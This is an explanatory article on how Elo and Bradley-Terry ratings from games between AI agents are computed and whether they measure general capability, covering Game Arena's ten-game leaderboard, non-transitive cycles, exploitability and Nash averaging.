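# Ratings from games between AI agents as measures of general capability

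## How a rating is computed from games

An Elo rating summarizes a player's results against other players as a number, and the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. Arpad Elo devised the system for chess. Researchers now use the same arithmetic to rank AI agents, programs that choose their own actions in pursuit of a goal. They have the agents compete at chess, poker, bargaining or some simulated task, record the winners, and fit a rating to each agent.

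The resulting list shows how its members fare against each other. Researchers disagree about how much more it shows. Some read a climb up the list as a gain in general capability. Others think a rating describes only the pool, the set of agents whose games produced it. Still others hold that an agent is only as good as its worst result against any opponent, or that capability needs a scale fixed outside the pool. Each view depends on some detail of how the rating is computed.

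### From chess tournaments to AI agents

The mathematics is older than Elo's system. In 1928 the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo proposed a way to rank the entrants of a chess tournament when they have not all played each other equally often. He gave each player an unknown positive number, the playing strength, and looked for the values that made the actual results most probable. He tried the method on the New York tournament of 1924. The statistician Glickman, in *Introductory note to 1928*, judges the paper far ahead of its time. The field then stayed mostly dormant for about 25 years, until Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the same model in 1952, apparently without knowing of Zermelo's work. It is now called the Bradley-Terry model.

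In 1959 the United States Chess Federation put Elo in charge of a committee to overhaul its ratings. The federation has used his system since 1960, and the World Chess Federation adopted it in 1970. In *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, Elo (1978) describes the system as converting rating differences into winning probabilities and back, and he thought it would suit any activity in which individuals or teams compete in pairs. Machine learning researchers later adopted it, and *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues, 2019) calls it the predominant way to rank agents that learn by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error guided by a reward.

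### The payoff matrix and the Elo formula

Suppose three agents, A, B and C, play 30 games per pair, with no draws. Each row below shows one agent's wins against the agent named at the top of each column.

| | against A | against B | against C | total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 22 | 22 | 44 |
| B | 8 | – | 22 | 30 |
| C | 8 | 8 | – | 16 |

Dividing each entry in this table by 30 gives a payoff matrix, which shows every agent's average result against every other agent. The entries are 0.73 above the diagonal and 0.27 below it. In this kind of work, "agent" and "strategy" are interchangeable because each whole program counts as one way of playing the game.

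The number of pairs in a payoff matrix grows faster than the number of models. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports on Game Arena, a platform run by Google DeepMind and the data-science site Kaggle, where 39 language models have played 147,015 matches across ten games. Those 39 models form 741 pairs. A rating list replaces the 741 pairwise results with 39 numbers, so it may lose some of the information in those results.

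The Bradley-Terry model does the compressing. It gives each agent i a single positive strength si and sets the chance of a win to that agent's share of the combined strength:

P(i beats j) = si / (si + sj)

An agent with strength 2 therefore beats an agent with strength 1 two times in three. The Elo scale is the same model with the strengths on a logarithmic footing. If Ri = 400 × log10(si), the formula becomes

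P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(Ri − Rj)/400))

| Rating lead | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |
| 800 | 99% |

Every further 400 points of rating difference multiplies the odds of winning by ten. Most systems count a draw as half a win and half a loss, so the predicted win percentage is an expected score when draws are possible. Two agents that draw all their games get the same ratings as two that each win half their games.

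The formula converts the gap between two ratings on a leaderboard into an expected score. On the Game Arena list that combines all ten games, Gemini 4 Carbon led in November 2026 with a rating of 424, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 361. That 63-point gap gives Carbon an expected score of about 59% against Argon. GPT-6 Luna was last with 78, and Carbon's expected score against it is about 88%.

### Fitting three agents

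Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the recorded results most probable, called the maximum-likelihood estimate. Zermelo's method finds them by repeated division. Every agent starts at strength 1. Each agent's new strength is then its total wins divided by a sum over its opponents, where each opponent's term is the number of games the two played divided by the sum of their current strengths.

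The first pass gives A a strength of 44 / (30/2 + 30/2), or 1.47, B a strength of 1.00 and C a strength of 0.53. A second pass with these values gives 1.62, 0.95 and 0.46. Each further pass spreads the values apart by a smaller amount, until A is twice as strong as B and B is twice as strong as C. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (Newman, 2022) rearranges the step to reach the same answer, in some cases more than a hundred times faster.

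A factor of two in strength is 400 × log10(2), or about 120 Elo points. If B is rated 1000, then A is rated 1120 and C is rated 880.

The ratings predict that, in 30 games per pairing, A beats B 20 times, B beats C 20 times, and A beats C 24 times. The actual number was 22 in each case. The fit matches each agent's total wins exactly (44, 30 and 16) but misses all three pairings. Taken alone, A's score of 22 to 8 against B would put A ahead by 176 points. The fitted lead is only 120, 56 points smaller, because the fit also includes the games against C, and A did no better in those than B did. Even in a pool of three, the rating gap between two agents depends partly on their results against the third.

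Some tables of results have no finite fit. As Newman shows, an agent that wins every game gets infinite strength, and one that loses every game gets zero. The same problem arises when one group of agents has never lost to another, or never met it. Glickman gives the general condition for a finite fit: however the players are split into two groups, someone in each group must have beaten someone in the other. In practice, most leaderboards add a small penalty or a starting assumption that pulls extreme strengths towards the middle, so an undefeated agent's published rating depends partly on how strong that penalty or assumption is.

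### One game at a time, or all games at once

Chess federations do not refit the whole history of chess after each tournament. Elo's update rule changes only the ratings of the two people who played:

new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score)

The actual score is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. The formula above gives the expected score. The K-factor, K, limits how much one game can change a rating.

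Suppose C now beats A in another game, and K is 32. A's expected score was 0.80 and its actual score is 0, so A loses 32 × 0.80, or about 26 points, and C gains the same number. A drops from 1120 to 1094 and C rises from 880 to 906, while B stays at 1000. If A had won as expected, it would have gained only about 6 points, and C would have lost the same number.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this rule as a single noisy step towards the maximum-likelihood ratings, with K as the length of the step. With a larger K, ratings respond faster to changes in skill but also fluctuate more with luck. Whatever the value of K, later games count more than earlier ones. If two agents start at 1000 and each beat the other once, the winner of the second game finishes about 3 points ahead.

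Giving recent games more weight suits human players. A chess player improves, ages or takes a year off, so last month's games are better evidence of present strength than those of ten years ago. A fixed AI model does not change, so the order of its games carries no information and it makes sense to fit them all together. Adding C's surprise win to the 90 earlier games and refitting lowers A's rating from 1120 to 1112, a fall of 8 points instead of 26. The result would be the same if the upset had come first.

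The best-known switch from one method to the other was at Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one, each vote counting as a game. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), an update from the research group behind the site, reports that game-by-game ratings had varied considerably with the order of the votes. At first, the group dealt with this by shuffling the votes a thousand times. It then moved to a single Bradley-Terry fit because the group had the full history and most of the models were static. Plomecka and colleagues do the same for Game Arena, because each version of a model has fixed weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour). A model with a changed harness (the software that shows it the game and turns its replies into moves) is listed as a new competitor.

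A "static" model may still change, because companies can alter it without changing its name. LMSYS at first treated the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 as one player. When it separated them, the March version was rated 1201 and the June version 1152. The model might really have got worse, but LMSYS also considered that the voters might have changed over those months, or that the older version had not had the chance to play newer opponents.

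Two later systems refine the game-by-game approach. Glickman's Glicko system gives each rating a margin of uncertainty that shrinks as the player plays and widens during a long absence. TrueSkill, a Bayesian system, represents each player's skill as a bell curve instead of a single number, and it extends to teams and to games with more than two sides. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) traces TrueSkill to matchmaking on Xbox Live.

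Batch fits need a separate estimate of uncertainty, which usually comes from the bootstrap. The analyst draws games at random from the recorded ones, allowing repeats, refits the ratings, and repeats this several hundred times to see how much the ratings vary. With 500 rounds, Plomecka and colleagues found 95% intervals about 14 points wide on average. These intervals account for luck in the games played, but not for the chance that the rating model is wrong.

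### A scale without a zero

The Elo formula uses only the difference between two ratings, Ri − Rj, so adding 500 to every rating changes no prediction. Ratings of 1120, 1000 and 880 are therefore equivalent to 120, 0 and −120. Likewise, multiplying all strengths by the same number leaves every agent's share unchanged. More games cannot determine which set of ratings is right, because they provide evidence only about the differences.

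Elo's rating scale has no natural fixed points. He compared it to the Richter scale for earthquakes and the decibel scale for sound levels, which also lack them, and contrasted it with temperature scales, which can use the freezing and boiling points of water. Someone therefore has to choose an agent or standard and hold its rating fixed as a reference, called the anchor.

The choices vary a good deal:

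- *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) centres its language-model ratings on 1500, with the reminder that only differences mean anything.
- *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* (2026) sets one particular language model at 1000. That model lies inside the cluster of models under comparison, which keeps the margins of error at about 30 to 39 points either way.
- In Game Arena's tables for single games the weakest model has 0. For the combined list, which has to survive the arrival of newcomers, Plomecka and colleagues hold fixed the average rating of 15 models that had not changed since the first release.

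An anchor gives the ratings a starting point, but it may not keep their meaning steady over the years as the pool of agents changes.

Because ratings have no fixed zero, ratings from unconnected pools of players can't be compared. Gemini 4 Carbon's rating for chess alone is 1648, which would be respectable for a human club player. But the model earned it against 38 other language models, on a scale where Claude Sonnet 4.5 has 0 because it came last, so the rating doesn't show that the model plays as well as a human rated 1648. Comparing the two ratings would require a player who competed in both pools, or a chain of pools with shared players that links them.

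### What the model takes for granted

The rating depends on two assumptions. The first is that a single number can describe an agent's strength against every opponent. An agent that attacks very well but defends very badly gets one number, just like an agent that is moderately good at both. The second is that the chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two ratings. A 100-point lead must therefore give the higher-rated agent a 64% chance of winning, whether the players are both beginners or both champions, and whatever their styles.

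*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects the different arguments that lead to the model. One of them, from the statistician I. J. Good in 1955, shows that the model's assumptions amount to a rule that odds multiply along a chain. If A is a 2-to-1 favourite over B, and B is a 2-to-1 favourite over C, then A must be a 4-to-1 favourite over C. Good's rule is equivalent to the Bradley-Terry model. The exact shape of the curve matters much less. In the 1920s the psychologist Louis Thurstone built a rival model on the bell curve, which Elo also used at first, and Hamilton and colleagues note that the two models usually give very similar fits.

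By multiplying odds, a rating list can predict results between models that have rarely played each other. On the Game Arena chess list, the gap of 1648 points between first and last implies odds of about 13,000 to 1. Nobody has observed such odds, because the schedule allowed at most 40 chess games for any pair. They come from multiplying the odds for many smaller gaps along the chain of models from first to last. This makes efficient use of scarce games if odds do multiply in this way, but if they don't, the error grows with the length of the chain. Plomecka and colleagues list as a limitation that their combined ranking assumes one strength can summarise play across ten different games.

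### Cycles, equilibrium and exploitability

Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest game that breaks the assumptions. If a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, the row player's payoff matrix is as follows.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The game, like chess and two-player poker, is zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. Bargaining, one of the ten games in Game Arena, is not zero-sum, because both sides score if they reach a deal and neither scores if they fail. Its results still enter the ratings as wins, draws or losses.

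A game or a pool is transitive if A beating B and B beating C implies that A beats C. The three agents in the worked example were transitive. Rock-paper-scissors is non-transitive because paper beats rock and rock beats scissors, but scissors beats paper. If three agents each always play a different move and meet equally often, each wins half its games and all three get the same rating. The formula then predicts a 50% chance in every match, even though the winner is certain. This is the standard example of Elo's failure, and Rowland and colleagues say that Elo has no predictive power in such games.

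A cycle can also produce unequal ratings, which makes it harder to notice. Suppose A had beaten B 30–0, B had beaten C 30–0, and C had beaten A 16–14. The totals are again 44, 30 and 16. When every pair has played the same number of games, the fit uses only the totals, so the ratings are again 1120, 1000 and 880. They still make A an 80% favourite over C, even though A lost more games to C than it won. Only the payoff matrix shows the cycle. How often the games used to test AI contain such cycles, and how large the cycles are, is an empirical question.

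Game theory can describe how good a strategy is without starting from a pool of agents. A best response is a strategy that does best against a given opponent. For example, paper is the best response to someone who always plays rock. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player and possibly randomised, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each move at random a third of the time. Every strategy earns zero on average against an opponent who does this, so neither player can gain by switching.

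Exploitability measures how far an agent's score falls below the equilibrium value when its opponent plays the best response to it. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium value is 0. A player who always plays rock loses a point every game to an opponent who always plays paper, so their exploitability is 1. If a player instead plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each, constant paper wins half the games, loses a quarter and draws the rest, so the player's exploitability is 0.25. A player who chooses all three moves equally often has an exploitability of 0.

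Players with the same rating can differ greatly in how exploitable they are. Suppose a pool has four players: one always plays rock, one always plays paper, one always plays scissors, and the fourth picks each move at random. Over a long schedule in which every pair plays equally often, all four average half a point per game, counting draws as half, so they end up with the same rating. Yet an opponent who notices the pattern can beat any of the first three in every game, while the fourth can't be exploited this way because its moves are random.

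## The case for ratings from play as a measure of general capability

A rating can hide how exploitable an agent is, but evaluators have to use some kind of test. The case for ratings from play begins with the flaws of other tests.

### Why fixed tests wear out

Most tests of AI systems are fixed sets of questions with known answers. *AI Evaluation* (Hernández-Orallo, 2014) explains that such a set loses its value when its problems are few and public, because developers specialise their systems for them. In the extreme case, a program only recognises which problem it faces and looks up a stored answer, a trick called the "big switch". More often, researchers build what they have learnt from the problems into the system, so the score partly measures the researchers.

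Language models have made this worse, because they learn from internet text that includes many test questions and their answers. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, the August 2025 announcement of Game Arena, starts from the concern that it can be hard to know whether a model has solved a problem or remembered the answer. It also raises the problem of saturation, in which a test stops showing differences between models as they approach a perfect score.

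The formula behind Elo helps to explain why tests saturate. Educational testers use nearly the same formula to predict whether a student will answer a question correctly, treating the question as an opponent whose strength never changes. Each result adds information about the player in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the player's chance of success. This value is 0.25 for an even contest, 0.08 against an opponent 400 points weaker, and 0.01 for a question that the model answers correctly 99% of the time. Once the leading models answer nearly every question correctly, more questions of the same difficulty add almost no information. A pool of opponents, however, gets stronger whenever someone enters a better model. Examiners can also keep a test informative by giving harder questions to stronger candidates, as Hernández-Orallo suggests for AI, but somebody has to produce those questions and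 keep them out of the training data.

Chatbot Arena largely avoids memorisation and saturation because its visitors bring their own questions and new models keep arriving. Google objects that the human preferences behind its ratings are subjective, whereas the rules of chess determine the winner regardless of style. *Werewolf Arena* (2024), in which language models play a party game of hidden roles against each other, adds that competition between models needs no human annotators and prevents future contamination by training data.

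The contamination argument is weaker for some games than others. Chess openings and master games are widely available online, and a model may well have memorised many of them. But a memorised game helps only until the opponent plays a different move, which usually happens early in chess.

### Intelligence among other agents

An older argument for testing agents against each other comes from attempts to define intelligence mathematically. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as performance across all computable environments, with more weight for simpler ones. An environment's weight is 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it, so an environment whose program is ten bits shorter counts 1,024 times as much.

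Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence*, object that this weighting nearly excludes other agents, because a world containing a creature that reacts intelligently takes a long program to describe and so gets almost no weight. They cite a study in which chimpanzees and human children handled space, quantities and causes about equally well, but the children had better social skills. They argue that if intelligence evolved among other living things, a definition of it should give weight to environments that contain them.

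An earlier test based on the mathematical approach also provided some practical evidence of a problem, since humans scored about the same on it as relatively simple learning programs. *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) gives the lack of other agents in the test as one possible explanation.

The 2011 proposal replaces Legg and Hutter's weighting with what its inventors call the Darwin-Wallace distribution. The procedure starts with a random environment and a population of random agents, mostly very simple ones. Each agent collects rewards between −1 and 1. After every step an agent dies with probability

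d = δ(1 − R)/2 + ε

where R is its average reward so far and δ and ε are small constants. With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, an agent with the best possible record has a 1% chance of dying at each step, and one with the worst has an 11% chance. New agents replace the dead. Now and then a new environment replaces the old one while the agents stay, which favours agents that adapt over agents that have specialised. The longer the process runs, the more capable the surviving agents tend to be, and the more demanding it is to do well among them.

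Nobody can compute this distribution exactly, so Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also describe a practical substitute. Testers place agents together, keep those with the best results, and test the next round of candidates among them. The method needs no human opponents and could in principle continue well past human ability. Game Arena loosely resembles it. Newer models keep entering, and in October 2026 the organisers stopped scheduling games for six older ones, although these were not simply the weakest.

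One objection is that the score now depends on which agents are present. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues point out that this makes the test circular, because a tester must know how intelligent the opponent is to know how hard a game is, and intelligence is what the test was supposed to measure. They write that choosing opponents at random would allow a comparison of two agents but not the construction of a universal scale. Starting with simple agents and building up to better ones avoids the circularity, but each level still depends on the agents below it. A highly intelligent agent may even score worse than a less intelligent one among simple agents, and the proposed remedy is to let it try again at a higher level.

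*Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests* (Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo, 2014) defines social intelligence as expected performance over a chosen set of environments and other agents, with chosen weights and roles, because the same intelligent agent is helpful as an ally and dangerous as an enemy. The researchers call it a relative property and warn that scores in most multi-agent tests mix social intelligence with many other abilities. So the researchers who argued for testing intelligence among other agents did not think this would produce an absolute scale by itself.

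### From Atari to Game Arena

Games have long been used to demonstrate progress in AI to the public. Google traces Game Arena back to DeepMind's work on Atari video games, the board game Go (AlphaGo) and the strategy game StarCraft II (AlphaStar). These programs were specialists. IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but Hernández-Orallo remarks that it was really the team behind the machine that defeated him.

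General-purpose language models were not built to play chess, and Google acknowledges that chess programs such as Stockfish would beat all of them. If a language model still plays well, it is presumably drawing on abilities that it can use elsewhere, such as planning ahead and adapting to an opponent. The announcement calls this kind of thinking analogous to what science and business require, but this is only an analogy. The inference from good play to general ability also gets weaker if developers start training their models on the games in the suite. Continuing to add games partly addresses this problem.

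Game Arena opened with a knockout chess exhibition on 5–7 August 2025 between eight models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI (*Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?*, 2025). OpenAI's o3 won. The ranking came from a separate all-play-all tournament. Google had promised over a hundred matches for every pair of models, but the organisers put the number at "40+" in a statement in Chessdom (2025). The models received the position as text, with no tools and no check on whether their moves were legal. o3 again came first, with an estimated human rating of 1686, and Grok came second with 1395.

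By November 2026, o3 ranked 17th of 39 in chess, 717 points behind the leader. That gap corresponds to an expected score of less than 2% against the leader. A test on which o3 had scored nearly full marks could not have shown an improvement this large.

Werewolf and poker joined Game Arena in February 2026. Chess players see the whole board, but Kelly (2026) argues in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that real decisions rarely come with such complete information. In Werewolf, a team of villagers talks and votes to find the werewolves hidden among them. Playing both sides tests a model on how well it detects deception and how well it deceives, without harm to anyone outside the game. Poker adds the luck of the deal, so players must judge risks and infer what the opponent holds. Werewolf has its own "equilibrium rating", which is calculated differently from Elo.

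Kelly calls the platform independent, though Google owns both DeepMind and Kaggle, and Google's Gemini models held the top two places in chess and Werewolf at the time. The code for the games and harnesses is public, so outsiders can at least inspect the conditions of play. According to The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games*, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said the industry needs more rigorous tests.

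### Ten games and what they demand

The combined leaderboard of November 2026 covers ten games, not including Werewolf. Plomecka and colleagues asked 15 AI researchers who were not co-authors to rate how much each game demands of six skills, from 0 (absent) to 5 (defining). The table gives the average ratings for three of the skills and the number of episodes (complete matches) in each game.

| Game | Episodes | Planning | Uncertainty and belief | Language |
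|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 8,838 | 4.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Checkers | 9,470 | 4.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Four in a Row | 15,256 | 4.5 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Dots and Boxes | 12,020 | 4.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Lines of Action | 9,928 | 4.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Dark Hex | 12,314 | 4.3 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| Poker | 29,932 | 2.9 | 4.9 | 0.8 |
| Bargaining | 28,326 | 2.1 | 4.1 | 1.1 |
| Coin Game | 11,319 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Word Association | 9,612 | 1.2 | 3.1 | 4.6 |

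Dark Hex is a connection game in which players can't see each other's stones. In the Coin Game, two copies of the same model must coordinate without communicating. Word Association is a version of Codenames in which one copy of a model gives a one-word clue and another copy guesses which words on a grid the clue refers to.

The games cover a wide range, which supports the argument for general capability. A model that was good only at searching ahead would struggle at bargaining. But the coverage is uneven, since five of the games are board games in which both players see everything, and language matters much in only one game. The researchers' ratings of the games are also rough, because only three researchers knew Lines of Action or the Coin Game well enough to rate it.

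### How the combined leaderboard works

Because each episode counts only as a win, draw or loss, a poker episode of 100 hands has the same effect on the ratings whether the winner finishes slightly ahead or takes nearly everything. This discards information, but it makes results comparable across games with very different scoring systems.

The next step stops the most-played games from dominating. Each result from a game with N episodes gets a weight of 1/N, so every game has a total weight of one. A chess result therefore counts about 3.2 times as much as a bargaining result. The weights reduce the combined share of the evidence from poker and bargaining from 40% to 20%. A single Bradley-Terry fit to all the weighted results then gives each model one strength.

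A scheduler chooses which games to play. For each pair of models in each game, it divides the estimated gap between them by the uncertainty in that gap, then converts the result into a confidence that the two are ranked in the right order. While the confidence is 95% or less, the pair keeps its full quota of episodes, which in most games is 20 in each seating order. Above 95%, the quota shrinks, slowly at first. For example, a quota of 100 falls to 78 at 98% and to 48 at 99%. If later results lower the confidence, the quota rises again. The models also swap seats and replay from the same starting conditions, so that neither benefits from moving first.

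Most of the money therefore goes to close contests. Pairs within 40 points of each other played about 96% of their maximum number of episodes, compared with 16% for pairs at least 500 points apart. The scheduler used 147,015 episodes instead of 384,200, which cut the cost from $3.8 million to $1.4 million. However, it mistakenly counted every episode of the two team games as four results, so it underestimated the remaining uncertainty and stopped some pairings too soon. Plomecka and colleagues calculate that without this error the scheduler would still have saved at least 53% of the episodes, instead of 62%.

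They could test the scheduler on one complete set of real games, an earlier chess tournament in which all 18 models had played each other 40 times. In 200 replays of the records, the scheduler needed an average of 1,462 of the 6,120 games, ranked 98.9% of pairs of models in the same order as the full tournament, and always produced the same top five. It could not reliably reproduce the order of the top two, but the full tournament had not settled that order either, because the leader was ahead by 7 points with a margin of error of more than 60 either way.

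### The ranking in November 2026

The top six models, with 95% bootstrap intervals, were as follows.

| Rank | Model | Rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 424 | 416–432 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 361 | 354–368 |
| 3 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 356 | 349–364 |
| 4 | GPT-6 Astra | 313 | 306–321 |
| 5 | GPT-5.5 | 284 | 277–290 |
| 6 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 278 | 272–285 |

Carbon's lead is far larger than the margin of error. The order of Argon and Fable 5.2 is uncertain, and a 5-point lead corresponds to an expected score of only 50.7% anyway. The same holds for GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Across the list, the data separate 691 of the 741 pairs of models, but only 11 of the 38 pairs that are adjacent in the ranking. The leaderboard is therefore useful for sorting models into broad levels, but much less so for ranking two similar models.

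The top three models have no poker results because the public poker data stop on 8 October, so their ratings rest on nine games, while GPT-6 Astra's rests on ten. Plomecka and colleagues checked the effect of such gaps by comparing the full list with a ranking of the 26 models that had played every game. Only 5 of 325 pairs were in a different order, which is reassuring about those 26 models, but the top three are not among them.

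### How much depends on the method

Six reasonable alternatives to the published method of combining the ten games included averaging each model's win rates, averaging its ranks, pooling all the episodes without weights, and giving equal weight to categories of games rather than single games. Each alternative reversed the order of between 20 and 31 of the 741 pairs of models, and none moved a model by more than five places. The same four models took the top four places under the published method and five of the alternatives. Giving equal weight to categories, the sixth alternative, reduces the influence of the many board games and puts GPT-5.5 fourth, just ahead of GPT-6 Astra.

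Leaving out any one game had a slightly smaller effect. It reversed the order of between 10 and 26 pairs, and the top four stayed the top four every time. This is the study's best evidence for a general ability, since no single game accounts for the leaders' position. The evidence would be stronger if the games were less alike, because removing chess still leaves four board games with similar demands.

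In another, less reassuring check, Plomecka and colleagues removed each model in turn and simulated its return, drawing the results from its fitted strength in each separate game. The top three models each ended 61 to 71 points below their published ratings, about as much as Carbon's lead over Argon. The drop came from the scheduling, not from chance. The simulated scheduler stopped lopsided pairings after two episodes, while the real one had played about seven, so the returning model played a larger share of its episodes against opponents of similar strength.

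The choice of who plays whom affects the combined ratings because a model's strength varies from game to game. If each model were equally strong in all ten games, this choice would hardly matter, because results against strong and weak opponents would imply the same rating. The average gap between two models is 235 points within a single game and 92 points on the combined scale. The published intervals do not include the effect of choosing the matchups.

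*A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* uses the same kind of data, some 38,000 matches among 57 models (and some humans) in 30 games, but describes each model by a small set of skills instead of one overall strength. It also separates winning from reliability, so that losing on time or through repeated invalid moves counts differently from being outplayed. These skill profiles keep more of the information, but they can't be used to rank the models in a single order unless someone decides how much each skill should count.

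The combined leaderboard counts all ten games equally. Plomecka and colleagues list this as a limitation because it ignores how much the games overlap and how well each one separates the models. They list the assumption of a single transitive strength as another limitation, and they also state that every rating depends on the pool of models, the set of games, the rules for excluding episodes and the matches that were played.

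## The case that a rating describes the pool of opponents

Plomecka and colleagues mention the pool of opponents as a caveat, but it is the main point for researchers who approach evaluation through game theory, many of them also at Google DeepMind. An Elo rating works much like an average over opponents, so it changes when the list of opponents changes. These researchers want the game itself, rather than whoever happened to enter, to determine how much each opponent counts.

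### Entering Rock twice

Suppose four agents play rock-paper-scissors. One always plays paper, one always plays scissors, and two always play rock. Every pair meets equally often, and a draw counts as half a win.

| | Rock 1 | Rock 2 | Paper | Scissors | average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock 1 | – | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Rock 2 | 0.5 | – | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Paper | 1 | 1 | – | 0 | 0.67 |
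| Scissors | 0 | 0 | 1 | – | 0.33 |

With only one Rock, all three strategies would have averaged 0.50. The second Rock gives Paper another win and Scissors another loss, so Paper comes first and Scissors last, although every strategy plays as before. With nine Rocks, Paper's average would be 0.90. Elo ratings shift in the same way. A Bradley-Terry fit to the table with two Rocks puts Paper 92 points above the Rocks and Scissors 92 points below them. These ratings imply that Paper has a 74% chance of beating Scissors, but Paper always loses to Scissors.

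The second Rock is a clone, an agent that performs the same or almost the same as one already in the pool. AI leaderboards probably contain many near-clones, because companies enter several versions of the same model. All 39 models on Game Arena's combined list come from four companies. People can also deliberately inflate an agent's Elo rating by entering many copies of an opponent it beats, as *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) points out.

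Similar games can have the same effect as similar agents. In Game Arena's first combined release, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost equal ratings of 247 and 243. When they played each other at checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes and Lines of Action, Opus 5 won 54 games, drew 1 and lost 13. Sol won all eight of their chess games and 118 of their 200 poker episodes. In bargaining, Sol won eight episodes, drew twelve and lost two. Opus 5 would probably pull ahead if the organisers added a few more board games like the first four, and Sol probably would if they added more games like poker.

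Whether this is a fault depends on what the pool represents. If half of an agent's future opponents will play rock, Paper is the best choice and the plain average gives the right answer. But the entrants on an AI leaderboard are mostly whatever companies have released lately, not a sample of future opponents.

Researchers who use game theory to evaluate agents look for rating methods that are clone-invariant, meaning that a copy of an agent always gets the same rating as the original and leaves all other ratings unchanged. With such a method, organisers could include every agent and task they have without first deciding which ones are redundant.

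### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues get this property by treating the evaluation as a game of its own. Imagine two managers who each choose one agent from the pool without knowing the other's choice. Each manager's payoff is the log-odds of their own agent winning, which is 0 for an even match, 4.6 for a 99% chance and −4.6 for a 1% chance. The managers may also choose at random, with any probabilities they like. In a Nash equilibrium of this game, each manager uses a mixture of agents that no agent in the pool beats on average. An agent's rating, called its Nash average, is its expected payoff against that mixture:

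rating of i = sum over all j of (weight of j) × (log-odds of i beating j)

A certain win has infinite log-odds, so the rock-paper-scissors example uses payoffs of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The equilibrium weights are 1/6 for each Rock, 1/3 for Paper and 1/3 for Scissors. Paper's rating is 1/6 + 1/6 − 1/3 = 0. Each Rock gets 1/3 − 1/3 = 0, and Scissors gets 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/6 = 0. All four tie, as the three strategies did when there was only one Rock.

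Splitting Rock's third unevenly between the two copies would also give an equilibrium. To get a single answer, Balduzzi and colleagues choose the equilibrium with the greatest entropy, the one that spreads its weight most evenly. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) gives a short proof that this equilibrium is unique. In a two-player zero-sum game, any mixture of two equilibria is itself an equilibrium. If two equilibria tied for the greatest entropy, a mixture of them would have even more, so a tie is impossible.

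Weak agents do not affect the other agents' ratings either. An agent that resigns at once would get no weight and a rating of −1, and the other ratings would stay at 0. But the other agents' plain averages would all rise, with Paper's going from 0.67 to 0.75. If one agent has better than even odds against each of the others, it gets all the weight, and every agent's rating is its result against that agent.

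The weights also help in choosing test opponents. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019) applied Nash averaging to ten trained teams, and only three received any weight. The three had different styles and formed a cycle. Team A won or drew 59.7% of its games against team B, and team B won or drew 71.1% against team C.

Balduzzi and colleagues also applied the idea to tasks, using published results of 20 agents, including a human player, on 54 Atari games. One manager now picks an agent, and the other picks a game to make that agent's score as low as possible. The human tied for first place with the best programs. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the programs had seemed superior because the set of games happened to suit them. But the tie depends on the second manager, who gives most of the weight to games on which a program does badly. A program that beats the human on most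 games can therefore still only tie.

### Predicting the results of a cycle

A rating list should perhaps also predict who will win, and for that a set of ties is not much help. Multidimensional Elo, from the same paper, keeps the ordinary rating r and gives each agent at least two further numbers, a and b:

log-odds of i beating j = ri − rj + (ai × bj − bi × aj)

An agent's two extra numbers can be read as its position on a map. If agents A and B are the same distance from the centre, the term in brackets raises A's predicted chance of beating B when B is less than half a turn anticlockwise from A. If Rock, Scissors and Paper are placed anticlockwise in that order, a third of a turn apart, each beats the next, and their ordinary ratings can all be 0. More pairs of numbers can describe more complicated cycles.

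Balduzzi and colleagues tested this on results among seven versions of AlphaGo and another Go program, Zen. Three of these eight programs form a cycle.

| Result | Actual | Elo | Multidimensional Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo with value network beats AlphaGo with policy network | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| AlphaGo with policy network beats Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen beats AlphaGo with value network | 60% | 42% | 55% |

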